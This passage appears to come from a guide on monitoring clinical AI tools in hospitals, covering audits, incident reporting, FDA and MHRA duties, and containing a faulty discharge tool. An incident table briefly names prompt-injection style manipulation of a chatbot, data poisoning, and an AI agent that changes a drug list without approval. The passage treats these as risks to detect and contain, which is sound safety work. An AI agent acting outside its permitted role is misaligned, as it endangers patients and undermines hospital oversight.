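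Data from a silent test avoid both problems because the scores could not have influenced treatment. The hospital can then introduce the tool one ward at a time and compare patients' outcomes with those on wards still waiting for it. If fewer patients deteriorate on the wards with the tool, a low share of correct alerts matters less. Randomly withholding some alerts would give stronger evidence, but this is hard to justify if staff already believe the alerts help patients.

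### Auditing a sample of notes

Clinicians can check generated text most directly by comparing a sample of notes with the recordings or records behind them. A small sample can miss serious errors, however. If 2% of notes contain one, a random sample of 100 notes has about a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of including none of them.

When an audit finds no errors, the hospital can still calculate an upper limit for the true error rate. The usual limit is the rate at which a sample with no errors would occur only 5% of the time. For n audited notes, this rate p satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

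| Notes reviewed | Chance of finding no serious errors if the true rate is 2% | Upper limit if none are found |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36% | 6% |
| 100 | 13% | 3% |
| 150 | 5% | 2% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 1% |

These figures assume that the auditors notice every error. If they catch only half, the upper limits double, and 100 notes with no detected errors are compatible with an error rate of 6%. Auditors also need the original recording, since the note alone won't reveal an omission. If the hospital deletes recordings as soon as doctors sign their notes, auditors can't check for omissions.

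Showing that an error rate has changed takes far more notes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%, a hospital would need to audit about 1,100 notes before the change and 1,100 after. At ten minutes per note, that is more than 360 hours of a clinician's time. Most hospitals are unlikely to do this for every update, so they need faster ways to decide which notes to examine.

### Automated checks of generated text

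A second AI model can compare every note with its source, as the Mount Sinai team's detector did for record summaries. Joyce and colleagues include this approach, "AI checking AI", among the ways to detect drift. The approach is most useful for choosing which notes people should review.

Suppose an AI scribe writes 10,000 notes a month, 2% of which contain a serious error. The checker flags 90% of the notes with serious errors and 5% of the rest. It flags 670 notes in total, of which 180 contain a serious error. Clinicians who reviewed 670 random notes would expect to find only about 13 with a serious error.

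The flagged notes can't give the overall error rate, because nobody has reviewed the notes the checker passed. The hospital still needs to review a small random sample of notes to estimate that rate and to test the checker. An automated check against the record also can't catch mistakes in the record itself, so a summary that repeats a wrong dose from the record will pass. Omissions are difficult too, because the checker has to distinguish missing facts that matter from those that don't.

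### Edit rates and user feedback

The edit rate is the share of a draft that clinicians change before they sign or send it. Software can easily calculate it for every note, and a sudden rise after an update is a good reason to investigate.

A low edit rate can mean that the AI's drafts are good or that clinicians aren't reading them carefully. At NYU Langone, the drafts that residents edited less contained more inaccuracies. A high edit rate can just reflect doctors' style preferences.

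The hospital therefore also has to measure the catch rate. Marcus Schabacker, head of the US patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, makes the same point about AI-assisted X-rays in Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026).

Joyce and colleagues also suggest a thumbs-down button for output that looks wrong or strange. It is quick to press and can reveal a new fault the same day. But clinicians can only report errors they notice, so most omissions and other plausible mistakes will go unreported. Busy staff may not report even the errors they do notice. Fewer button presses could mean that the notes have improved or that staff have stopped using the button. A formal incident report gives investigators more detail but takes more effort to write.

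### Retesting after updates

A hospital can keep a fixed set of test cases with known correct answers and rerun them after every update. Because the cases stay the same, a drop in performance must come from the software rather than a change in patients. For an AI scribe, the set might include recordings in which the patient's answer about allergies is inaudible, several people speak, or a drug name is easy to mishear.

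Language models can give different answers to the same question, as the Mount Sinai tool often did, so testing an update requires running each case several times before and after it. The repeated runs show whether the two versions differ by more than this ordinary variation.

The hospital also has to know when a tool has been updated. In their guidance, the Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to decide at the time of purchase who is responsible for monitoring a tool, and to arrange for vendors to report changes that might require an extra check. If a vendor won't report its updates, the hospital can run the test set on a schedule, perhaps every week.

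*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a proposal from the US think tank Paragon Health Institute, recommends repeating the original tests at increasing intervals for AI medical devices that adapt to new data. This should catch unstable devices early and reduce testing of stable ones over time. Reusing the original data would also spare hospitals from building new tests. However, a stable record is weak evidence about how a substantially new version will perform, so the schedule should restart after each major update. Repeating the original tests also can't detect changes in a hospital's patients. For devices whose output varies because of their design, Paragon instead recommends monitoring performance in actual use.

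### Tools that changed because of monitoring

One widely used tool for identifying patients who might need extra care used healthcare costs as a stand-in for future health needs. Black patients often had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients, and the tool underestimated their needs. Bhagavathula and Williams report that analyses of the problem led to the redesign of commercial algorithms.

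The case also shows why it matters which outcome a hospital uses to check a tool. If a hospital had compared the tool's predictions with patients' later costs, it could have found the predictions accurate for both groups. The problem became clear only when researchers compared the scores with how ill the patients were.

Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic chain, monitored its AI tool during routine use by comparing clinicians who saw the tool's red alerts with a group whose alerts were hidden. The comparison helped Penda tell whether the alerts were prompting corrections or clinicians would have made them anyway, and it suggested that showing the alerts made little difference at first. After Penda made the tool faster and coached its clinicians, they left fewer alerts unresolved.

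### How many hospitals test their tools

A 2025 study in *Health Affairs* used a 2023 survey of more than 2,400 US hospitals. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias.

Using federal data for 2024, Chang and colleagues found that 71% of hospitals with predictive AI had tested all or most of their models for accuracy and 57% had done so for bias, up from 63% and 44% in 2023. The shares that had tested at least a few models were higher, at 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias, but the all-or-most figures are the fairer comparison with the Health Affairs results. In the same 2024 survey, 58% of hospitals reported monitoring all or most of their models after launch.

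The results varied by type of hospital:

| Hospitals with predictive AI, 2024 | Tested all or most models for accuracy | Tested all or most for bias | Monitored all or most after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (under 100 beds) | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Medium (100 to 399 beds) | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| Large (400 beds or more) | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |

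Large hospitals were 9 to 12 percentage points ahead of small ones, and hospitals in a larger system were 24 to 35 points ahead of independent ones. A small hospital in a system can probably rely on the system's data and specialists, while an independent one has to find its own.

Some of the hospitals that test least already use newer tools. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) analysed the same 2024 survey in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*. Among hospitals with predictive models, 47% carried out all three checks on most or all of their models, and 33% did not carry out any of the checks on most of them. In this second group, 28% were already using generative AI in their EHR.

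These figures probably overstate how well hospitals monitor their tools. One person answered for each hospital, and "evaluated" could mean anything from a single test to continuous monitoring. The questions also covered only predictive models, and generative tools, which are harder to test, have since spread quickly. In an industry survey described in *CCM and KLAS Research Report* (Pennic, 2026), 93% of health systems used AI, but fewer than half had a dedicated data environment for testing it.

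### Pooling results between hospitals

Sharing results would help hospitals that see too few cases to monitor a tool well on their own. If 30 hospitals each audit 100 notes from the same version of an AI scribe and find no serious errors, the upper limit on the serious error rate is about 0.1% for the group, compared with 3% for each hospital alone.

The American College of Radiology runs a registry that automatically collects results from some AI tools. Joyce and colleagues report that it sends each organisation its own results and can reveal wider trends sooner than a single hospital could find them. Paragon Health Institute proposes similar registries for other AI devices. These registries would share summary figures rather than individual patients' records.

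An AI tool can perform well on average across many hospitals and still have a serious fault at one of them. The accuracy of Epic's first sepsis model, for example, varied widely between sites. Each hospital therefore needs to see how its own results compare with those of similar hospitals.

In November 2026, Schabacker said that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in everyday use. ECRI was seeking hospitals to take part, but Health Data Management reports that Schabacker gave no timetable.

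## How AI errors are reported and investigated

A staff report usually begins with one patient. Suppose a hospital pharmacist reads a discharge summary that an AI tool drafted and a doctor signed. It lists the patient's daily dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, as 5 mg, but the doctors cut the dose to 2 mg that morning. The pharmacist can phone the ward and get the summary corrected within minutes. To protect later patients, someone also has to learn that an AI tool was involved, find out why it gave the old dose, and tell the people who can fix the tool.

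### Duke Health's reporting system

Duke Health, a health system in North Carolina, manages more than 100 algorithms. It added AI to its existing safety reports instead of building a separate system. Joyce and colleagues, one of whom directs Duke's AI governance programme, describe the process.

The person who notices a problem fills in the usual safety report and flags that AI may have been involved. When a report is flagged, the usual review also includes a clinician with AI expertise, whom Duke calls the AI clinical reviewer, and a central monitor from the AI governance team. They look for the root cause with the tool's clinical owner and model owner. In the warfarin case, the clinical owner could explain how doctors use the summaries, and the model owner could find out which notes the tool had read.

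The clinical reviewer records what happened, why, and how much harm it caused or could have caused. The two owners then put the fix in place. Severe events also go to the leaders of AI governance, and any continuing danger to patients needs an urgent response before the investigation ends. Nicoleta Economou, who directs the programme, said at an event that the reviewers work with the people accountable for a tool but reach their own conclusions (Healthcare Innovation, March 2026). This independence is useful because the owners may have chosen the tool themselves and may be reluctant to blame it.

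Staff can send lesser concerns, such as a confusing screen or a tool that doesn't fit the way nurses work, to an issues inbox. Duke keeps these in a separate central store. They don't count as safety events, but several complaints about the same screen may explain a later error.

A hospital also needs a quick way to record errors that doctors correct before signing a note. At the University of California, Davis, 5.3% of an AI scribe's drafts contained a potentially serious error. At that rate, a hospital that produces 10,000 drafts a month would have about 530 drafts with such an error, and reporting them all would take about 88 hours if each formal report took ten minutes. Few doctors would do it, so the hospital should decide which corrected errors need a full report and collect the rest with something like a thumbs-down button.

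Duke's dashboards show trends in the reports by tool, location and severity, from near misses to actual harm. They normalise the counts, presumably to allow for how much staff use each tool. For example, ten reports about a scribe that wrote 50,000 notes are less worrying than four about a scribe that wrote 2,000, because the second scribe's rate is ten times higher. Even a rise in the adjusted count may only mean that staff have become better at reporting.

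Duke was still introducing the flag in March 2026, so its system is a sensible design but not yet a proven one.

### Errors that staff do not link to AI

MedStar Health has a similar option in its safety reports, but Raj Ratwani calls it "a weak solution" that won't catch much. Staff may notice a problem and blame something other than the AI. The pharmacist in the example sees a wrong dose above a doctor's signature and would probably report it as the doctor's mistake.

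Even people who work in safety often can't tell whether they have come across an AI error. ECRI surveyed 124 people in 2026, most of them leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey was small, so these figures are rough, but it is worrying that so many respondents were unsure.

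A flag might capture few errors. Suppose 100 AI errors get into signed records each month. Staff notice 30 of them and report a fifth of those, or six. If they link half of these reports to AI, the hospital receives three flagged reports. If the tool's errors then double, the hospital should expect six flagged reports a month. But when the average is three, chance alone produces six or more in about one month out of twelve, so managers could easily dismiss the increase.

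Hospitals can rely less on what the reporter knows. Some health systems have an AI specialist review every safety report that might involve an AI tool. The reporting software could also list the AI tools that recently produced output about the patient, so the reporter would only have to choose one. The list would require a reliable link between each output and the patient's record, but Economou says many hospitals have no consistent way to trace an event to a particular AI system.

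MedStar is also working towards regular tests of its AI tools. Ratwani compares them to a test from Leapfrog, a US nonprofit, in which hospitals enter simulated orders to see whether their software warns about dangerous ones. Such tests can find faults that nobody on the wards has reported.

### Finding the cause

A root cause analysis is a structured investigation of why an event happened and how to prevent it from happening again. The name is slightly misleading because most events have several causes. Partly for this reason, England's National Health Service (NHS) has moved towards broader reviews of how the whole system of care worked.

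*From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 paper on AI safety in healthcare, proposes a standard set of contents for AI incident reports. These include the product and version, the input, the output, the user's response and what happened next. The investigators of the warfarin error would need to answer at least five questions:

| What to establish | Question in the warfarin case | Record needed |
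|---|---|---|
| Input | Did the tool receive the note with the new dose? | The exact text the tool received, and when |
| Model version | Did anyone change the tool recently? | Versions of the model, its instructions and its settings |
| Displayed output | What did the doctor see on the screen? | The draft as displayed, with any warnings or links |
| Clinician's response | Did the doctor check or edit the dose? | Edits, opened links and time of signing |
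| Other patients | Which other summaries gave an old dose? | A searchable log of all outputs |

When a document drafted by an AI tool gives a patient's old dose instead of the new one, the fix depends on where the error arose. If the tool reads only notes that doctors finish before midnight, and the new dose was recorded later, the model never received it. A better model would make the same mistake, so the hospital has to change which notes reach the tool. If the new dose was in the input and the model still used the old one, the vendor has to fix the model or its instructions. If the draft gave the right dose and the doctor changed it, the tool did not cause the error.

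Investigators can also run the saved input through the tool again. If 18 of 20 runs give the old dose, the fault is fairly consistent, and engineers can check whether a correction removes it. If only one run does, they will need many more runs to test a correction, and it will be harder to work out which other patients the fault affected.

Investigators need the tool's original output because rerunning the tool may produce a different summary. If the hospital didn't save the original, a second run might produce a correct summary and lead investigators to wrongly conclude that the doctor had introduced the error. The version number also matters, although some commercial scribes don't provide one.

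Logs of clinicians' actions need careful interpretation. If most doctors on a ward sign summaries within eight seconds, the problem is the way the hospital has organised review. Disciplining one doctor who signed after six seconds won't solve it, even though the log can make that doctor look careless. Staff are also less likely to report errors if they expect managers to use the logs against them.

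To find other patients exposed to the error, the hospital has to decide who was at risk. Suppose the tool has written 4,000 discharge summaries since its last update, and 45 of them, about 1%, gave an old warfarin dose. If the fault could appear only in the 60 patients whose warfarin dose changed on the day they went home, the tool was wrong for 75% of the patients at risk. The 75% figure is much more useful for deciding how serious the fault is and whose records to check first.

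For a prediction tool, the log must also include scores that did not trigger an alert. Without them, an investigator can't tell whether a sepsis tool gave a patient a low score, failed to run, or produced an alert that never reached the nurse.

The AI system's logs contain a lot of sensitive patient information, and some of it is stored on the vendor's computers. The hospital has to decide before launch how long to keep the logs, who may read them, and how to quickly get the ones the vendor holds.

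### Reporting to other organisations

The vendor is usually the first outside organisation to contact because it can correct the fault for all its customers. Joyce and colleagues recommend agreeing on a process for the hospital and vendor to investigate together. However, a vendor has commercial reasons to keep a fault quiet, so hospitals also need other ways to warn each other.

US hospitals can report AI errors to a patient safety organization (PSO), a federally listed body that collects and analyses safety reports from many healthcare providers. A 2005 law makes the material that hospitals prepare for a PSO confidential and generally keeps it out of court, but it doesn't protect the patient's original medical record. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to record AI events in their internal systems and, where appropriate, send details to a PSO without identifying patients.

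Confidential reports are usually more useful than anonymous ones for investigating AI. *AIRS*, a reporting system run by the US anaesthesia safety organization AQI, accepts both, but only people who report confidentially get a reference number and can return to add or change details. An AI investigation may depend on a detail that the reporter has to look up later, such as the software version.

Hospitals can also report AI errors and near misses to ECRI, which has run a free, confidential network for reporting problems with medical technology since 1972. ECRI expanded the network to cover AI in August 2026 and had begun receiving AI reports by November, according to Health Data Management. The network accepts reports about AI tools in general as well as medical devices, so a hospital can report an AI scribe. ECRI's clinical and engineering experts investigate each report and tell the sender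 what they found. According to ECRI's *Report A Device or Clinical AI Problem*, if they believe a device is hazardous, they notify the manufacturer and encourage it to correct the problem, and they may also publish an alert. ECRI can't order a correction, because it is not a regulator.

For medical devices, US hospitals and manufacturers also have legal duties to report. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out the main ones:

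| Event that a device may have caused | Hospital's duty | Manufacturer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Tell the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days | Tell the FDA within 30 days |
| Serious injury | Tell the manufacturer within 10 working days, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | Tell the FDA within 30 days |
| Malfunction likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again | None | Tell the FDA within 30 days |

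The manufacturer has five working days to report a fault if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals can report malfunctions voluntarily, but if a radiologist catches a dangerous fault in an image-reading device and nobody is hurt, the hospital doesn't have to tell anyone outside. The manufacturer would have to report the fault if it knew, but it may never hear about it.

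These duties apply only to tools that count as medical devices. The FDA regulates some clinical decision support as a device, but Joyce and colleagues note that many documentation and administrative tools fall outside its authority. These include many of the generative tools that US hospitals have adopted fastest, such as AI scribes. If the discharge tool in the warfarin example is not a device, the hospital has no duty to send the FDA a device report, even if the patient dies. State rules may still require it to report the death.

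In the United Kingdom, staff and patients can report problems with medical devices, including software and AI that qualify as devices, through the Yellow Card scheme. The medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), runs the scheme. Manufacturers must report serious incidents to the MHRA, and rules that took effect in Great Britain in June 2025 cut the usual deadline from 30 days to 15. In England, NHS organisations also record safety events, including near misses, in a national service called Learn from Patient Safety Events.

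The UK may also classify more AI scribes as medical devices than the US does. NHS England's 2025 guidance treats a scribe that uses generative AI to summarise consultations as likely to be a medical device. The same product could therefore be subject to device-reporting rules in the UK but not in the US.

### What device reports can prove

In February 2026, Reuters published an investigation of AI-enabled medical devices that drew heavily on reports to the FDA. Tuoi Tre News published the full text as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). One device was the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus surgery. Its maker announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the software.

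The FDA received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries involving the TruDi surgical device in the roughly three years before AI was added to it, and at least 100 in about four years afterwards. The later reports describe at least 10 injuries, including two patients who allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, said the reports show only that surgeons were using the device when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the AI to the injuries.

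Reports per year rose about ninefold, which is a good reason to investigate. But the increase could also occur if the system were just as safe and surgeons used it in nine times as many operations. Publicity or lawsuits could also have led to more reports, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident. To test whether the AI was responsible, investigators would need the number of operations that used each version of the software, logs of where the system showed the instruments on the screen, and evidence of where the instruments actually were.

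It is also hard to tell how many device reports involve AI. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices, but only 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The true number of AI errors could be higher, because a surgeon may not recognise a software fault, or lower, because much of the software in an AI device is ordinary code.

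Sixteen of the reports claimed that AI-assisted heart monitors from Medtronic had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It said some of the others involved problems with how data was displayed, but declined to explain every case fully. Medtronic may well be right, but outsiders can't check its conclusion from the reports.

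Many reports also lack basic facts. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 FDA reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. None gave the location of the event, and 32% gave no date. Information on whether the reporter was a health professional was missing from 73%, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. Two reports were classified as deaths, but both descriptions indicated that the device was not responsible.

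Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the events. This doesn't show that those devices were unusually dangerous, because their manufacturers may have sold more of them or reported problems more diligently. The database has no usage figures to help settle this.

The categories suit AI poorly as well. A detection tool with 90% sensitivity misses one in ten cases even when it works as designed, so a single missed tumour doesn't prove that it malfunctioned. If drift reduces its sensitivity to 70%, each miss still looks the same. Babic and colleagues argue that problems such as drift and bias don't fit the usual idea of a device malfunction. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a related difficulty elsewhere, where researchers had to screen reports from several regulators by hand because the standard device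 names had no codes for AI.

The reports are becoming easier to search. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single public database for reports on the products it regulates, and planned to add medical devices by the end of May. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's note for companies, says the reporting duties remain the same and warns that outsiders may misinterpret the data. Faster publication could help people notice clusters of similar reports sooner, but it won't fix incomplete reports.

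### Voluntary or mandatory reporting

The Joint Commission and CHAI favour voluntary reporting to an independent organisation that keeps the hospital's identity hidden. They argue that this would spread lessons without new regulations that might hold back useful AI. Confidentiality should also make people more candid, because a hospital that fears a lawsuit has good reason to stay silent if its report could become public. Joyce and colleagues suggest that lawmakers consider safe harbors, legal protections for organisations that share safety information.

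A voluntary reporting system is well suited to near misses, but it can't show how common errors are. Hospitals that monitor their tools poorly will probably report less, so a product they use heavily could look safer than it is. The vendor, which may have received the same complaint from 50 hospitals, doesn't have to report anything. Hiding the hospital's identity is reasonable, but if the shared report also leaves out the product and version, other hospitals can't tell whether they have the same problem.

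Compulsory reporting achieves little if the regulator accepts poor reports. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, describes a study of device manufacturers' reports to the FDA, in which researchers found that the agency had allowed some companies to submit "incomplete, inaccurate, and delayed" information. This led to an undercount of at least 12,000 adverse events.

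Mandatory reports still have the important advantage that outsiders can read them. Reuters could count the TruDi reports because the FDA publishes device reports. If hospitals had sent the same information only to a PSO, the law would have kept it confidential, and the public might not have learned that the number of reports had risen.

There is a good case for requiring vendors to report serious harm and dangerous recurring faults, even when their tools are not medical devices. Vendors hear from many hospitals, and they can supply the version history and usage figures that current reports lack. Extending this duty to every near miss would be a mistake. A single hospital could have hundreds of corrected errors by AI scribes a month, and a regulator that received them all would struggle to find the few that needed urgent attention.

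## Escalation and containment: from the bedside to switching the tool off

After staff report a fault, the AI tool keeps running until someone restricts it or switches it off. Escalation means passing the problem to a person with the authority to do that, and containment means limiting the damage while the hospital finds the cause. Staff first protect the patient they are treating, save the faulty output, report it, judge how serious and widespread the problem is, and notify the people who can act. The hospital then contains the tool, switches to manual work, looks for other affected patients and tells them what happened. It repairs and retests the tool before restarting it. Many of these steps overlap.

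An invented case shows how they fit together. A hospital discharges 120 patients a day, and an AI tool drafts every discharge summary, including the list of medicines to take at home. At 10 p.m. on a Monday, the vendor installs an update. From then on, the tool sometimes leaves out an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots, if doctors paused it for a procedure and later restarted it. A patient who follows such a list could stop taking the drug and have a stroke. Nobody at the hospital knows about the fault until Thursday afternoon.

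### The main US guidance

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) has a chapter on AI incidents. The Council is a coalition of healthcare organisations and companies that advises the US government on threats to the sector. Its guide is voluntary and mainly about cybersecurity, but it also covers ordinary failures. It sorts incidents into six categories:

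| Category | What happens | Example in the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Model failure or performance degradation | Output falls below the tested standard | A sepsis model's sensitivity drops from 85% to 60% |
| Model compromise or adversarial manipulation | Someone deliberately changes the tool's behaviour | Hidden instructions make a chatbot give harmful advice |
| Data poisoning | Someone or something corrupts the training data or live data | A corrupted laboratory feed makes a diagnostic tool less accurate |
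| Privacy breach | The tool exposes patient information | A language model reproduces patient identifiers from its training data |
| Unauthorised action by an AI agent | An agent does something outside its permitted role | An agent changes the hospital's drug list without approval |
| Supply chain compromise | A component that the tool depends on has a weakness | One flawed underlying model affects four clinical tools |

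The invented case is a model failure, but at first the staff can't tell it from tampering, so the security lead needs to hear about it early.

The guide also assigns the work:

| Task | Who does it | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and classify the incident; switch off the tool or start the fallback | Security operations, IT operations | CISO for security, CMO for clinical safety |
| Work out which patients and decisions the incident affected, and over what period | Clinical review team, quality staff, patient safety officer | CMO |
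| Preserve evidence, revoke the tool's access, contain agents, coordinate with the vendor | Security team, IT operations, access management team | CISO, general counsel |
| Retest the model, correct the causes, notify regulators | Data scientists and engineers, compliance, regulatory affairs | AI program lead, general counsel |
| Rehearse incidents at least once a year | Security team, AI program lead | CISO |

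This division of work suits a cyberattack better than a clinical fault. Security and IT staff would see nothing unusual in the invented case, because the tool is running normally and producing tidy summaries. The guide lists clinicians' safety reports as a way to detect incidents, but its table gives bedside staff no role, and its response-plan template names the CISO or security director as incident commander for every category. A hospital could reasonably put a clinician in charge when there is no sign of an attack, as long as it decides in advance who has standing authority to stop each tool.

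Very little evidence shows how well such procedures work. Joyce and colleagues found no widely adopted procedures for keeping patients safe when hospitals use clinical AI. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review that proposes similar measures, found no evaluation of whether they reduce harm. Neither work reports how long hospitals take to stop a faulty tool, nor does the Council's guide. The advice is mostly sensible, but it rests on expert opinion and experience with other kinds of incident.

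### Protecting the patient and saving the output

The person who notices the error should first make sure that the patient gets the right care. This can be hard for junior staff when a colleague has already turned the AI's output into an instruction. Scientific American describes a nurse named Hart, whose patient triggered an AI sepsis alert. The charge nurse told Hart to give intravenous fluids, but he refused because the patient had a dialysis catheter and he feared that the fluid would end up in her lungs. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead.

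The patient got different treatment because a doctor happened to be within earshot. A hospital shouldn't rely on that. Staff need to know which doctor to call for a second opinion, and that they can hold an AI-prompted order while they ask. That doctor has to answer within minutes, because a patient with real sepsis can't wait long for treatment.

In the invented case, a pharmacist reads a signed discharge summary at 2:10 p.m. on Thursday. The discharge orders include apixaban, an anticoagulant, but the summary omits it. The patient is waiting for a ride home. The pharmacist phones the ward, and by 2:20 a doctor has confirmed that the patient should take the drug and issued a corrected summary.

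Before the doctor corrects the summary, the pharmacist saves a copy of the original, with the time and the patient's record number. Otherwise, investigators may have no proof of what the tool wrote. The Council also advises hospitals to preserve the model, its settings and its logs before anyone starts a repair. Reinstalling the software may fix the fault but destroy this evidence. If the tool runs on the vendor's computers, the hospital can only ask the vendor to preserve the evidence, and it should ask at once.

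The pharmacist then checks the last six patients who went home on anticoagulants and finds a second omission. At 2:35 p.m. she files a safety report, flags the AI tool and phones the on-call number for urgent safety problems. The phone call matters because if she only filed the form and the patient safety officer read it the next morning, the tool would draft another 60 summaries that day.

### Triage by severity and spread

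Triage means deciding how urgent the incident is and who needs to deal with it. The Council's guide sets out four things to establish:

- which patients and decisions the fault may have affected, and over what period
- whether any patient needs urgent action, such as a review of their orders
- whether the tool is still running and the fault is continuing
- whether the hospital has to notify a regulator.

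The incident chapter sets no triage levels or deadlines for the hospital's response. A separate template for reports to the board grades incidents as critical, high, medium or low but doesn't define these grades, so each hospital has to write its own levels for now. In November 2025, the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Sector Publishes Previews to AI Cybersecurity Guidances* (2025) announced plans for AI incident playbooks, which could fill in some of the missing detail.

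The Council's companion document for tools that hospitals buy, the *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), bases severity on five factors: actual or potential harm to patients, exposure of personal data, disruption to the hospital, regulatory consequences and damage to its reputation. Including potential harm is important because neither of the pharmacist's two patients is known to have come to harm, so a hospital that graded incidents by the harm already done would treat this one as minor. It is better to grade an incident by its worst plausible result and how many patients could face it.

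The pharmacist found one omission in the six extra summaries she checked, so the true share among patients on anticoagulants could be anywhere from under 1% to about 64%. That range is too wide to estimate yet how many patients are affected, but a second case makes a one-off mistake much less likely. Waiting for a better estimate would mean sending more patients home with faulty lists.

A hospital can avoid some of this debate by agreeing on triggers before launch. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* suggests suspending a tool after a serious error caused by the system, or when the error rate passes a set limit. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a practical review for laboratories, recommends separate thresholds for a warning and a stop. In the invented case, the hospital's rule for high-risk medicines is that if the tool makes the same error for two patients, the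 executive on call must decide within 30 minutes whether to stop it.

Triage can also fail because managers want to keep a tool. The Next Web's *Medical AI was meant to help* describes a lawsuit in which a former Mayo Clinic leader alleges that people there overrode the safeguards on an AI tool even though its error rate was 67%. These claims are unproven, and the error rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as an error. As with routine monitoring, someone from outside the team that introduced the tool should take part in triage.

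### Notifying the people who can act

At 2:45 p.m., the patient safety officer, the tool's clinical owner and its model owner join a call with the deputy CMO, who is on call. The model owner mentions Monday's update, which is the most useful fact so far because it suggests when the fault began. A hospital that doesn't know when its vendors update their tools would have to work out that date from patients' records.

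Doctors and nurses need instructions, not just a message saying "We are aware of an issue with discharge summaries." In this case, the instructions to doctors are to stop using the tool and to check the anticoagulants on every summary for patients still in the building. The message goes out through the wards' paging system because doctors may not read an email until the evening.

The hospital also calls the vendor, whose other customers may have the same fault. Often the vendor has to notify the hospital too. The Council's guide recommends contracts that give vendors 72 hours to report security breaches affecting customer data. For compromised models, poisoned data and integrity failures, it calls for notice without unreasonable delay, and within 72 hours where the law or the contract requires notice. As an example, the companion guide gives a range of 2 to 24 hours, depending on severity.

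The shorter limits are much safer for clinical faults. In the invented case, about 3% of signed summaries omit an anticoagulant. If another hospital had found the fault first and the vendor took 72 hours to pass on the warning, this hospital would send out another 360 summaries in that time, about 11 of them with the omission.

### Choosing how to contain the tool

A hospital can warn users, restrict the tool, go back to an earlier version or switch it off. The table compares these options for the invented case. It is based on the 3% rate, which the hospital will learn only later, and on the assumption that a warning would help doctors catch half of the omissions they now miss.

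| Option | Patients per day sent home with an anticoagulant missing from the list | Extra work for doctors per day |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3.6 | None |
| Warn doctors to check the list | 1.8 | 2 hours, at 1 minute per summary |
| Switch off the medicine list only | None from this fault | 8 hours, at 4 minutes per summary |
| Return to the earlier version | None from this fault, if that version was sound | Little, but the change may take a day or more |
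| Switch off the whole tool | None from this fault | 30 hours, at 15 minutes per summary |

A warning is quick to issue, but it relies on busy doctors to find omissions, which they often miss. It is reasonable for minor errors, or for the few minutes before a stronger measure takes effect.

Restricting a tool's use is often the best choice once staff know where the fault lies. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, a paper on EU rules for AI medical devices, considers a tool that rules out significant prostate cancer on some scans without a radiologist. If the manufacturer warned that the tool was missing cancers under one scanner setting, a hospital could send all scans taken with that setting to a radiologist and keep using the tool for the rest. If the hospital is wrong about which patients or settings the fault affects, other patients may still be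 exposed to it.

Going back to an earlier version, or rollback, can fix a problem that an update caused. But it may also bring back faults that the update fixed, and the earlier version may not work properly with other software that has changed since. The companion guide therefore recommends a shortened round of testing before the hospital uses the old version again. With many tools, only the vendor can do the rollback. If the vendor doesn't number its versions, the hospital may be unable to confirm which one it is now using.

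Switching off an AI agent's software may not be enough, because the agent could be halfway through a series of actions. The Council recommends being able to interrupt the sequence, hold any pending actions for a person to review, and save a record of what the agent had done. A half-finished task can itself be dangerous. For example, if an agent has cancelled a patient's old appointment but not booked the new one, the patient has no appointment until someone books it.

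At 3 p.m., the deputy CMO switches off the whole tool. The team knows about the missing anticoagulants but can't yet say whether the tool is also dropping allergies or follow-up appointments. A few hours of extra typing is a minor burden compared with a possible stroke. The hospital can loosen the restriction when it knows more.

### When stopping a tool could cause harm

Switching off a discharge tool completely is easy to justify because doctors can write summaries without it. The decision is harder if staff depend on the tool to notice sick patients. In the Council's example, a sepsis model's sensitivity falls from 85% to 60%. If 50 patients develop sepsis, the model now flags 30 of them instead of about 43. Switching it off would lose those 30 alerts too.

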